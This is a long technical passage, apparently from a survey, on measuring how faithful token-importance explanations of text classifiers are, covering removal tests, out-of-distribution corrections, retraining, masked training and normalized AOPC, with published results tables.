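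The classifier's confidence rises when "drags" is removed because the word counted against the positive label. The word still ranks second because the ranking ignores whether a score is positive or negative. Such rankings are common. For example, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) removes words in order of the absolute value of their scores. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia from text, separates averages of signed scores from averages of absolute scores and predicts that the probability will fall only when tokens with positive scores are missing.

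A method that correctly identifies "drags" as influential can therefore get a lower comprehensiveness score than one that overlooks it. Using the absolute change in probability, as some measures do, would not help, because the effects of "superb" and "drags" partly cancel when both words are removed. If a method gives signed scores, the evaluator should rank the tokens by their support for the predicted label before running the test.

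The longest cut-offs also tend to be the least informative. On film-review sentences and news articles, Zhao and Aletras found that beyond a certain length, real attribution methods became harder to tell from random scores. They suggest this happens because a long random selection already contains enough of the evidence.

### What removal showed in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues ran these tests on the same classifiers and token rankings they had compared with human marks. Each cell lists AOPC comprehensiveness (higher is better), then AOPC sufficiency (lower is better).

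| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
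| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME has the best scores on both tests for six of the seven datasets, and gradients do best on Evidence Inference. Attention is often hardly better than choosing tokens at random. On e-SNLI, removing LIME's top tokens lowered the probability by an average of 0.437, compared with 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random tokens. On the same dataset, keeping only the highest-attention tokens preserved the predictions less well than keeping random ones. Movie Reviews is the only dataset on which attention clearly beats the random baseline on both tests.

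In Movie Reviews, attention matched the human annotations better than LIME did (AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). The same pattern held in MultiRC and CoS-E. DeYoung and colleagues took this as support for earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

The pattern doesn't hold on FEVER and e-SNLI, where LIME did better than attention on both AUPRC and comprehensiveness. The results on Evidence Inference and BoolQ are inconclusive, because attention's high AUPRC there may come from tied scores and no method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.05. The classifiers for these two datasets were also poor, with label F1 scores of 0.429 and 0.471. Comprehensiveness near zero could mean that the rankings were bad, or that the classifier's confidence depended so little on the text that no ranking could have done well.

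LIME also has an advantage in this comparison because it scores words by nearly the same procedure as the test. Its lead is good evidence that it predicts the effects of deleting words. However, texts with missing words are unlike the ones the classifier learned from, so those effects may not fully reflect how it handles normal text.

The other columns can be interpreted only by comparison with the random column. On CoS-E, for example, attention's comprehensiveness is 0.080, only slightly above the 0.072 for random tokens. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by its random baseline, so values above one are better than chance. By this method, LIME's comprehensiveness on e-SNLI would be 5.4 and attention's 1.3. The ratio becomes useless when the baseline is close to zero, as on BoolQ, where it is safer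 to report both the score and the baseline.

DeYoung and colleagues did not run the tests on systems that make hard selections, which they regarded as faithful by construction. The predictor in a select-then-predict model receives only the rationale, so sufficiency is automatically zero and uninformative.

Researchers now apply the same measures to language models. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations on 200 texts from each of eight datasets. Faithfulness scores often got worse, sometimes while the models' accuracy stayed the same, so accuracy is a poor guide to how explanations will score after such a change. The explanations themselves may be no less accurate, because scores could also worsen if a smaller model spreads its reliance over more words.

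### When the text repeats the evidence

Removing a rationale may have little effect even though the classifier used it. Suppose a logistic regression gives "superb" and "wonderful" weights of 3.0 each and every other word a weight of zero. For the review "A superb cast and a wonderful script", the weights total 6.0 and the probability of a positive label is 0.998. Removing "superb" halves the total but only lowers the probability to 0.953, so the word's comprehensiveness is 0.045. Removing both words lowers the probability to 0.50, for a comprehensiveness of 0.498.

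In this case the evaluator could measure the contribution of "superb" by the change in the total (the log-odds) instead of the probability. That doesn't always work. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that applies a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting one leaves the whole penalty in place, so neither appears to matter when tested alone.

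Carton and colleagues found a real case in a Wikipedia comment that contained two insults, only one of which the annotators had marked. The marked insult alone preserved the prediction completely, but removing it lowered the probability by just 0.001. It therefore scores perfectly on the sufficiency test and close to zero on the comprehensiveness test. The low comprehensiveness score doesn't show that the classifier ignored the marked insult, because the other insult was still in the comment.

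Longer texts often repeat evidence. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested networks that give an attention weight to each sentence of a question or review. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the predicted label changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In each of four datasets, the label stayed the same after both changes for 84% to 90% of the test texts. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it.

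Carton and colleagues developed a way to detect redundancy within a rationale. They randomly drop a growing share of its tokens and recalculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both scaled so that higher is better. If the rationale contains repeated evidence, sufficiency falls slowly because the remaining tokens still support the label. Comprehensiveness falls quickly because each dropped token returns to the rest of the text, where it can support the label by itself.

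The review with "superb" and "wonderful" is an example. When the rationale contains both words, the probability does not fall in the sufficiency test and falls by 0.498 in the comprehensiveness test. When it contains only one of them, the probability falls by 0.045 in both tests, so the rationale is still nearly sufficient but looks almost unnecessary.

Words that support a prediction only in combination, such as "sits" and "laying", should produce the opposite pattern. Dropping one makes the rationale insufficient, but comprehensiveness stays high because the dropped word can't restore the prediction on its own. If both scores change slowly, the rationale probably contains many irrelevant words. Carton and colleagues found that human rationales were mostly redundant in three datasets of single texts, including Movie Reviews, and depended more on combinations of words in e-SNLI and MultiRC.

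Low comprehensiveness with good sufficiency is a reason to check the rest of the text for more evidence before calling a rationale unfaithful. AOPC helps only if the ranking places all the repeated evidence near the top.

### Removing tokens until the label changes

A decision-flip test removes tokens in ranked order until the predicted label changes. The score is the number or share of tokens removed, and lower is better. Because the test continues past repeated evidence, the evaluator doesn't have to choose how many tokens to remove. Most people also find "the label changed after four words" easier to understand than an average fall of 0.21.

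With a cut-off of 0.50, the ten-token review becomes negative when "superb" is removed. It becomes positive again when "drags" is also removed, and stays positive, at 0.55, after "acting" is removed. The first flip alone would make the ranking look excellent, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* checks the label after each removal and averages the results. Over the first three removals, the label differs from the original one time in three.

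Serrano and Smith used decision flips to compare attention rankings with gradient rankings. They removed items at the attention layer, after the network had mixed information between words. In every model that did such mixing, following the gradient ranking changed the label with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as following the attention ranking did. Attention rankings therefore often failed to find the smallest set of items whose removal would change the label.

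Labels often flipped only after many items had been removed, whichever ranking determined the order. For some models, more than half the texts kept their label until nearly every item was gone. Labels flipped much sooner in networks where each word could draw information only from its close neighbors. This suggests that the other networks spread the evidence across many positions, so no short list of positions could explain their decisions.

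*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports large improvements from adding task-specific information to the attention mechanism. On ADR, a dataset about adverse drug reactions, the share of tokens needed to flip a prediction fell from 77% to 34%. On MIMIC, a dataset of hospital records, the number fell from 220 tokens to 44. A reader could plausibly check 44 tokens but probably not 220. But the models were trained differently, so some of the improvement could come from labels that were easier to change rather than from better token rankings. Counting how many tokens each model needs for a flip when the tokens are ranked at random would help to separate the two explanations.

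The test is also coarse because it records only whether the label changes. A prediction at 0.51 may flip after losing a trivial word, while one at 0.99 can lose much of its support without flipping. If the classifier predicts the same label for an empty text, the label may never change. Serrano and Smith excluded texts whose label never changed. Finding a decision flip can take hundreds of runs of the classifier for a film review of average length, compared with six for AOPC with ERASER's cut-offs.

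### Removing part of each token

The tests so far either keep a token or remove it completely, and they ignore differences in importance within the rationale. Two methods that select the same three words get the same score, even if one weights them equally and the other puts nearly all the weight on "superb".

Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the scores of all tokens. The soft tests set some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero at random:

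$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$. The test multiplies each number in $x_i$ by the matching entry of $e_i$, which is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. Soft sufficiency sets $q_i$ to the token's importance score $a_i$, so important tokens stay largely intact. Soft comprehensiveness sets $q_i$ to $1 - a_i$, so important tokens lose the most entries. In the ten-token review, soft comprehensiveness would zero out about 90% of the vector for "superb", 60% for "drags" and 50% for "acting". The evaluator then compares the classifier's probability before and after, as in the hard tests.

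This removes the need to choose a rationale length, and Zhao and Aletras expected partly erased texts to disturb the classifier less than texts with whole words missing. But the results depend on the scale of the scores. Attention weights that sum to one over 300 tokens average 0.003, so soft comprehensiveness would erase almost nothing unless the evaluator rescaled them.

Zhao and Aletras checked how often each test rated a real attribution method's scores above random scores for the same text. Across five methods and four datasets, switching from the hard to the soft version raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. However, soft comprehensiveness did slightly worse than the hard version on MultiRC, and soft sufficiency did much worse on AG News.

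A coin toss would pick the real method half the time, so even the best of these averages is barely above chance. Ties may explain some of the poor results, since they count as failures and the formulas turn every negative fall into zero. Some of the attribution methods may also really have been no better than random. Either way, the comparison gives stronger evidence that the soft tests are an improvement on the hard ones than that either kind measures faithfulness reliably.

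Hard and soft tests can also favor different systems. Muscato and colleagues compared two BERT models trained on majority marks from HateXplain. Supervised Rational Attention had the better hard sufficiency, −0.013 against 0.067 for Masked Rationale Prediction, but the worse soft sufficiency, 0.283 against 0.145. Across about ten configurations, the correlation between the hard and soft versions was 0.41 for comprehensiveness and −0.46 for sufficiency. On the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.21. These rough estimates don't support using a soft score in place of the hard one.

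## Correcting for unnatural inputs and differences between models

Two problems can distort any score from a removal test. The classifier's confidence may fall because a text with missing words is unnatural, rather than because the evidence is gone. The scores also depend on how a classifier combines its evidence, so equally accurate explanations of two classifiers can score differently.

### Why shortened texts are a problem

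*LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of cutting "The movie was bad" down to "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences has probably seen few inputs like this, so the shortened text is out-of-distribution.

The effect can be very large in image classification. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a uniform color. A network trained on intact photographs had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact images and 0.5% on the damaged ones. A network trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53% on damaged images. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information the task required, and most of the first network's loss of accuracy came from the unfamiliar format.

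Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument was incomplete. If the evaluator replaces some words and a trained classifier changes its prediction, the replacement caused the change. A classifier that handled such texts better would be a different classifier, so its behavior doesn't show what this one did.

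People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data. Hase and colleagues call explanations that don't "socially misaligned", a term they took from Jacovi and Goldberg. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The training data never contained the mask token alone, so the classifier's response to it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Every importance score for this classifier depends on that response, and therefore on those accidents.

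### What to put in place of a removed word

An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing a replacement that disturbs the classifier less. Hase and colleagues compared five options.

| Replacement | What happens to the removed token |
|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears and the text becomes shorter |
| Mask token | A placeholder from the model's original training takes its place |
| Attention mask | It stays in the text, but the network cannot draw information from it |
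| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent it |
| Marginalization | A language model suggests words for the gap, and the evaluator averages the predictions over them |

The experiment used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and on SNLI, the inference dataset that e-SNLI extends. Accuracy was measured with 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens removed at random. The same tokens were removed for every replacement option, so any difference in accuracy between options came from the replacement.

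Mask tokens and attention masks preserved accuracy best. For RoBERTa, the better of the two beat the third-best option by up to 5.5 percentage points on SNLI and 4.7 on SST-2. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2, and marginalization was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

The result for marginalization shows that accuracy is an imperfect measure of how natural a text is. A language model's suggestions should read better than placeholders, but they can also add evidence for another label. For example, replacing "superb" with "terrible" in "The acting is superb" produces a natural sentence with the opposite sentiment. Fluent replacements, like the rewritten texts that *LIME-LLM* uses to build explanations, therefore need to be checked for such added evidence.

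Language models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masks for these models, because deletion would change the positions of the remaining tokens and require tokenizing the text again. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares deleting tokens to replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after excluding tokens that strongly suggest a label.

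In their illustration, a classifier gives a probability of 0.78 that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. The probability falls to 0.72 if every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" is deleted, and to 0.61 if the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The filled text has the right length but is hardly more natural than the shortened one.

Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranked highest and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats. This comparison partly corrects for unnatural inputs, because keeping a random 20% of the tokens damages the text about as much as keeping the top 20%.

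They tested seven language models on four English datasets, which gave 28 combinations for attention scores. Switching from deletion to filling the gaps moved the win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28. The largest change was for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. For Qwen on the same dataset, it was 77% with both methods. On the long reviews in IMDb, filling the gaps usually gave a higher win rate, possibly because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very broken text.

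With deletion, explanations did worse than random selections in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. Some of these had win rates too close to 50% to mean much, such as 49.4% and 49.6%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both replacements and treating any gap between the results as uncertainty. This takes little compute, since it requires no training, and it shows when a conclusion depends on how the evaluator removed the words.

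### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The evaluator takes every training and test example, removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new classifier on the modified training examples, and measures its accuracy on the modified test examples. If the attribution method is good, removing these features should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. Test examples with features removed are no longer unfamiliar inputs, because the new classifier was trained on similar ones.

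They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which placed those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On three large image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and a related method did no better than random rankings. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy estimates, were clearly better than random.

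ROAR requires a lot of compute. Eighteen methods, five levels of removal, three datasets and five training runs for each combination come to 1,350 trained networks. A more basic objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that ROAR tests a different classifier from the one the attribution method explained.

For the toy classifier that relies on "Spielberg", an accurate attribution method ranks the name first, so ROAR removes it from all the reviews. A new classifier trained on the edited reviews can learn from "superb" and other words of praise, and may be just as accurate. Little or no fall in accuracy would count against the method, even though it correctly identified what the original classifier used.

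*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade et al., 2021) adapted ROAR to text and reduced this problem. Its version, Recursive ROAR, replaces the top 10% of tokens with mask tokens, retrains the classifier, and recalculates the importance scores before masking the next 10%. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the first round might mask "great". The retrained classifier would then have to rely on "liked", so a faithful method should rank that word near the top in the next round.

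They summarized each result as the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the attribution method. The score is this area as a percentage of what it would be if the first masking step removed all useful information. A score of zero or less means that the method did no better than random masking.

| Dataset and method | Recurrent network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, gradients | 18.7 | 50.7 |
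| SNLI, integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| IMDb, gradients | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| IMDb, integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 |

No method was best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, for example, integrated gradients did worse than random masking for the recurrent network but were the best method for RoBERTa. Attention was among the best methods for the recurrent networks on every dataset except SST. This result differs from Jain and Wallace's conclusions about the same kind of network, but the two need not conflict. Retraining tests whether attention identifies words that are useful for the task, and Wiegreffe and Pinter had already found that it does. Madsen and colleagues say that their test evaluates an architecture rather than a specific trained model.

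Retraining can also leak the label. If an attribution method marks "bad" as evidence in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews but leaves it in positive ones, where it might occur in "not bad". The new classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. The resulting rise in accuracy makes the attribution method look worse than it is.

ROAR can also make a method look better than it is. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) calculated the importance of each pixel to image classifiers, then blurred the scores. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple form of smoothing improved it in 74.

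The likely reason is that blurred scores remove solid patches of an image, which a network can't easily fill in from neighboring pixels. When Song and colleagues removed 90% of each bird photograph as a single random rectangle, retrained accuracy was 5%, compared with 62% when they removed the same share as scattered random pixels. They tested only images. On text, methods that highlight whole phrases could have a similar advantage over those that highlight scattered words, so a fair random baseline should remove spans of similar length.

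Retraining can instead test whether the selected words contain enough information for the task. Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on human rationales alone and compared it with RoBERTa trained on full texts, testing both on rationales. Training on rationales improved accuracy in four of six datasets, which suggests that part of the full-text model's difficulty came from the unfamiliar format. The gain was clearest on e-SNLI, but it is hard to interpret there because the annotators' marks reveal much of the label.

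### Training classifiers to tolerate missing words

Another solution is to train the classifier on incomplete texts from the start and use it for both predictions and tests. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text to every batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This reduced accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what replaced those tokens hardly mattered any more.

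The scores on removal tests changed considerably. The table gives their results for LIME, converted to probabilities.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with incomplete texts | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
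| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset. Hase and colleagues attribute this to ordinary classifiers reacting erratically to strange texts, which makes it easier to find words whose removal reduces the confidence to zero. A classifier trained on incomplete texts may also learn to use more of the available evidence, which would make the removal of a few words matter less. It is hard to separate the two explanations by comparing raw scores from different classifiers.

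Training classifiers on incomplete texts sometimes changed the ranking of methods as well. Anchors searches for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. On SNLI, it had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary classifiers (0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better) but worse for classifiers trained on incomplete texts (0.31 against 0.27).

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends the idea to any amount of masking. The method leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa classifiers trained this way did as well on unmasked texts as ordinary classifiers, but needed about twice as many passes through the training data.

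They also tested whether the masked texts had become familiar to the classifiers. Their check compares a network's internal activations on masked test texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Only the classifiers they had trained with masking consistently showed no sign of a mismatch. Passing such a check can't prove that the texts are familiar, but few evaluations of removal tests include one.

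After this training, the evaluator can mask tokens in ranked order without retraining, recalculating the ranking after each step. On SST-2, the area between a method's performance curve and the random one was 12 percentage points for gradients and 14 for integrated gradients without their signs. Keeping the signs, so that words like "drags" ranked last, raised the figure for integrated gradients to 32. Leave-one-out, which masks each token in turn and records the change, scored 52 with signs.

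Like LIME on ERASER, leave-one-out benefits from its similarity to the test. Madsen and colleagues considered the test invalid for classifiers trained without masking, so they did not run it on them. Their evidence that training with masking makes explanations more faithful is therefore mainly an imperfect comparison with Recursive ROAR. The method also needs a model with a mask token, and they left extending it to text-generating models for later work.

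### Adapting a copy of the classifier

If the classifier is already in use, an evaluator can adapt a copy. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the copy on randomly masked inputs, masking no more than a set share. The test then removes a random subset of the top-ranked features, within the same limit. Evaluators can use the same copy for every attribution method, and random masks can't leak the label as ROAR's masks can.

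To check the test, they replaced increasing shares of an attribution method's scores with noise. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. They measured this with a rank correlation, signed here so that 1 is a perfect ranking. For one method on CIFAR-100 images, plain removal scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, so both ranked the versions in nearly reverse order. F-Fidelity scored 0.60.

On the text datasets SST-2 and BoolQ, however, plain removal already gave nearly perfect rankings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text classifiers tolerate missing words better than image classifiers tolerate missing pixels, and they prefer the simpler test when a classifier has this tolerance. They suggest checking for it by measuring the classifier's accuracy at several masking rates.

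That advice is sensible, but added noise is fairly easy for a test to detect. Choosing between LIME and integrated gradients is harder because both contain real information and make different mistakes. The 44-point gap for Llama-3.2 shows that unnatural inputs can still change a verdict on text. F-Fidelity, like ROAR, also tests a classifier other than the original. Basu and Chakraborty argue that someone auditing a deployed system needs results for the unmodified model, even if its predictions on incomplete texts are harder to interpret.

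### Human rationales and the empty text

Scores would not be comparable between classifiers even if the inputs were familiar. Carton and colleagues ran removal tests on human rationales from six datasets with four kinds of classifier. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but in five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The rationales' comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, higher than for the simpler classifiers.

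Some human rationales score badly because they leave out something the classifier needs. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997, an annotator did not mark the album's title. RoBERTa's confidence in its prediction fell by 0.995 when its input was only the marked words. In other cases, the score mostly reflects the classifier's default prediction.

Annotators correctly marked no words as a personal attack in the Wikipedia comment "makes sense . have a good one". The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so removing the whole comment lowers its confidence by only 0.029. Under the usual formula, the empty rationale is therefore almost perfectly sufficient.

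Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, the fall in probability when the classifier receives an empty text $\varnothing$:

$$d_0 = \max\big(0,\; m(x) - m(\varnothing)\big)$$

In the direction used here, their correction divides both scores by this number and limits the results to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{normalized comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x) - m(x \setminus r)}{d_0}, \qquad \text{normalized sufficiency} = \frac{m(x) - m(r)}{d_0}$$

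For the harmless comment, sufficiency becomes 0.029/0.029 = 1, the worst possible value. If the classifier gives an empty text a 0.50 probability of being positive, the null difference for the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout ." is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The rationale "drags", "acting" and "superb" had a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.10. Dividing by the null difference gives 0.83 and 0.33, so removing the three words eliminated most of the confidence that the text had added to the empty-text probability.

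Normalization also helped explain differences between labels. In FEVER, removing the human evidence had a larger effect when RoBERTa predicted that a text refuted a claim than when it predicted support. This difference largely disappeared after normalization, so the classifier's bias towards one label probably caused it. Similar differences remained in Movie Reviews and MultiRC. Evaluators should report results separately for each label, because an average over all texts would hide both patterns.

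The correction has a weakness, because an empty text is also an out-of-distribution input. Madsen and colleagues found that classifiers trained in the ordinary way did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always guesses the most common label, so $m(\varnothing)$ is an unreliable starting point for such classifiers. When the null difference is close to zero, small errors in it can also greatly change the normalized scores.

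Scores can differ even between two versions of the same classifier. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy leveled off after one pass through the training data, but the scores of the same human rationales kept fluctuating as training continued. A small advantage for one classifier's explanations could therefore depend on when its developer stopped training. Repeating the evaluation over several training runs would show how much of the difference is stable.

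### Why perfect explanations get different scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows the same dependence with models simple enough to explain perfectly. Each model takes four features with a value of 1 and adds up their weights. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in Model A, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in Model B. Both models output 1.0, and for each one the weights are a perfect attribution.

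Edin and colleagues calculate comprehensiveness as an AOPC. Unlike ERASER's version, theirs removes one feature at a time until none remain and doesn't count the step with nothing removed.

| Features removed | Fall in model A | Fall in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Model B scores higher because it puts most of its weight on one feature. Removing the features in the opposite order gives the lowest possible averages, 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B. These are also the best possible sufficiency scores, since this version of sufficiency removes the least important features first. Every attribution method therefore scores between 0.50 and 0.75 for A, and between 0.35 and 0.90 for B.

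The score ranges can be completely separate when features interact. One of their other models needs only one feature from each of two pairs, like a review that repeats its evidence, and its scores can range from 0.325 to 0.60. Another needs both features from each pair, and its scores range from 0.65 to 0.925. The worst possible ranking for the second model therefore scores higher than the best possible ranking for the first.

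Their solution is to rescale each score between the limits for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

This is the version in their algorithm. The equation in the paper's text subtracts the highest value in the numerator, apparently by mistake.

| Ranking of the features | Model A, raw | Model A, rescaled | Model B, raw | Model B, rescaled |
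|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | 0.725 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.77 |
| Completely reversed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

Both perfect rankings now score 1. The middle row shows how rescaling can reverse a comparison. Swapping the top two features is a small mistake in model A, where their weights are 0.4 and 0.3, but a serious one in model B, where they are 0.7 and 0.2. Model B still has the higher raw score, but model A has the higher rescaled score.

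### Finding the limits for real classifiers

For a real classifier, the evaluator has to search for the highest and lowest scores. An exact search tries all $N!$ orders in which the $N$ tokens could be removed, which is 24 orders for four tokens and about 479 million for twelve. Beam search is a faster approximation that builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the best $B$ partial orders at each step. The number of classifier runs grows with $B \times N^2$.

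With a beam size of 5, Edin and colleagues needed about a minute on a high-end graphics processor to find the limits for a 100-token text with BERT, and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. A beam size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but the news articles in AG News needed 1,000. They recommend doubling the beam size until the limits stop changing. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so the evaluator can reuse them for every method on the same classifier and texts.

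They tested twelve classifiers, built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness score was typically around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

The next table shows how closely the rankings before and after rescaling agreed, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 means the order did not change.

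| Dataset | Classifiers, comprehensiveness | Classifiers, sufficiency | Attribution methods, comprehensiveness | Attribution methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On AG News, rescaling almost completely changed the ranking of classifiers by comprehensiveness but left the ranking of attribution methods largely unchanged. The other datasets mostly show a weaker version of this pattern, except for sufficiency on SNLI. For a single text and classifier, rescaling can't change the order of the methods, because they share the same limits. The order can still change when scores are averaged over many texts, because a given difference between methods counts for more on a text whose limits are closer together.

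Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compared raw AOPC scores between models, including work by Hase and colleagues. Some of these studies concluded that a new architecture or training method made a classifier's explanations more faithful. The classifiers may instead have scored better because they relied on fewer words, which can be useful but doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate.

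Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs. The search for the limits runs the classifier on thousands of partly masked texts and keeps the most extreme results, some of which may occur only because the inputs are strange. Systems can also be designed to exploit the classifier's abnormal outputs on such inputs. The limits are more trustworthy for a classifier trained to handle masked text.

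### Which comparison needs which correction

| What the evaluator wants to compare | Suitable correction |
|---|---|
| Attribution methods on a classifier already in use | Two kinds of replacement, with random selections of the same size; no rescaling |
| Attribution methods on a classifier still in development | Training on randomly masked texts |
| Explanations of different classifiers | Normalized AOPC, preferably with masked training for all of them |
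| Results for different labels | Separate scores for each label, divided by the null difference |
| One score with the best score possible | Normalized AOPC |
| The amount of task information in different selections of words | Retraining on the selected or remaining words |

For the first comparison, mask tokens or attention masks are the better default if the model supports them, and deletion can serve as the second replacement. If the best attribution method differs between the two, the evaluator can adapt a copy of the classifier to masked texts and check which result it reproduces. Because this tests the copy, the report on the original classifier should still include the disagreement.

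The search may take too long to use on long documents when comparing classifiers. A random sample of a hundred shorter texts would take under two hours per classifier at BERT's rate of one minute per text. If even that takes too long, it is better to report how each classifier's explanations compare with random selections than to rank the classifiers by their raw scores.

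## How a system can score well without giving evidence

The selector in a select-then-predict model reads the whole text, so it can classify the text itself and pass the result to the predictor through its choice of tokens. Such a model can therefore be unfaithful, although DeYoung and colleagues regarded these models as faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected tokens.

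*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a selector that outputs a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor only has to learn which mark goes with which label. Most film reviews contain both marks, so the system could be about as accurate as an ordinary classifier. Its rationale would be one token long and have a perfect sufficiency score. The predictor does rely on the full stop, but a full stop is no evidence that a film is good, and the words that decided the label are missing from the rationale.

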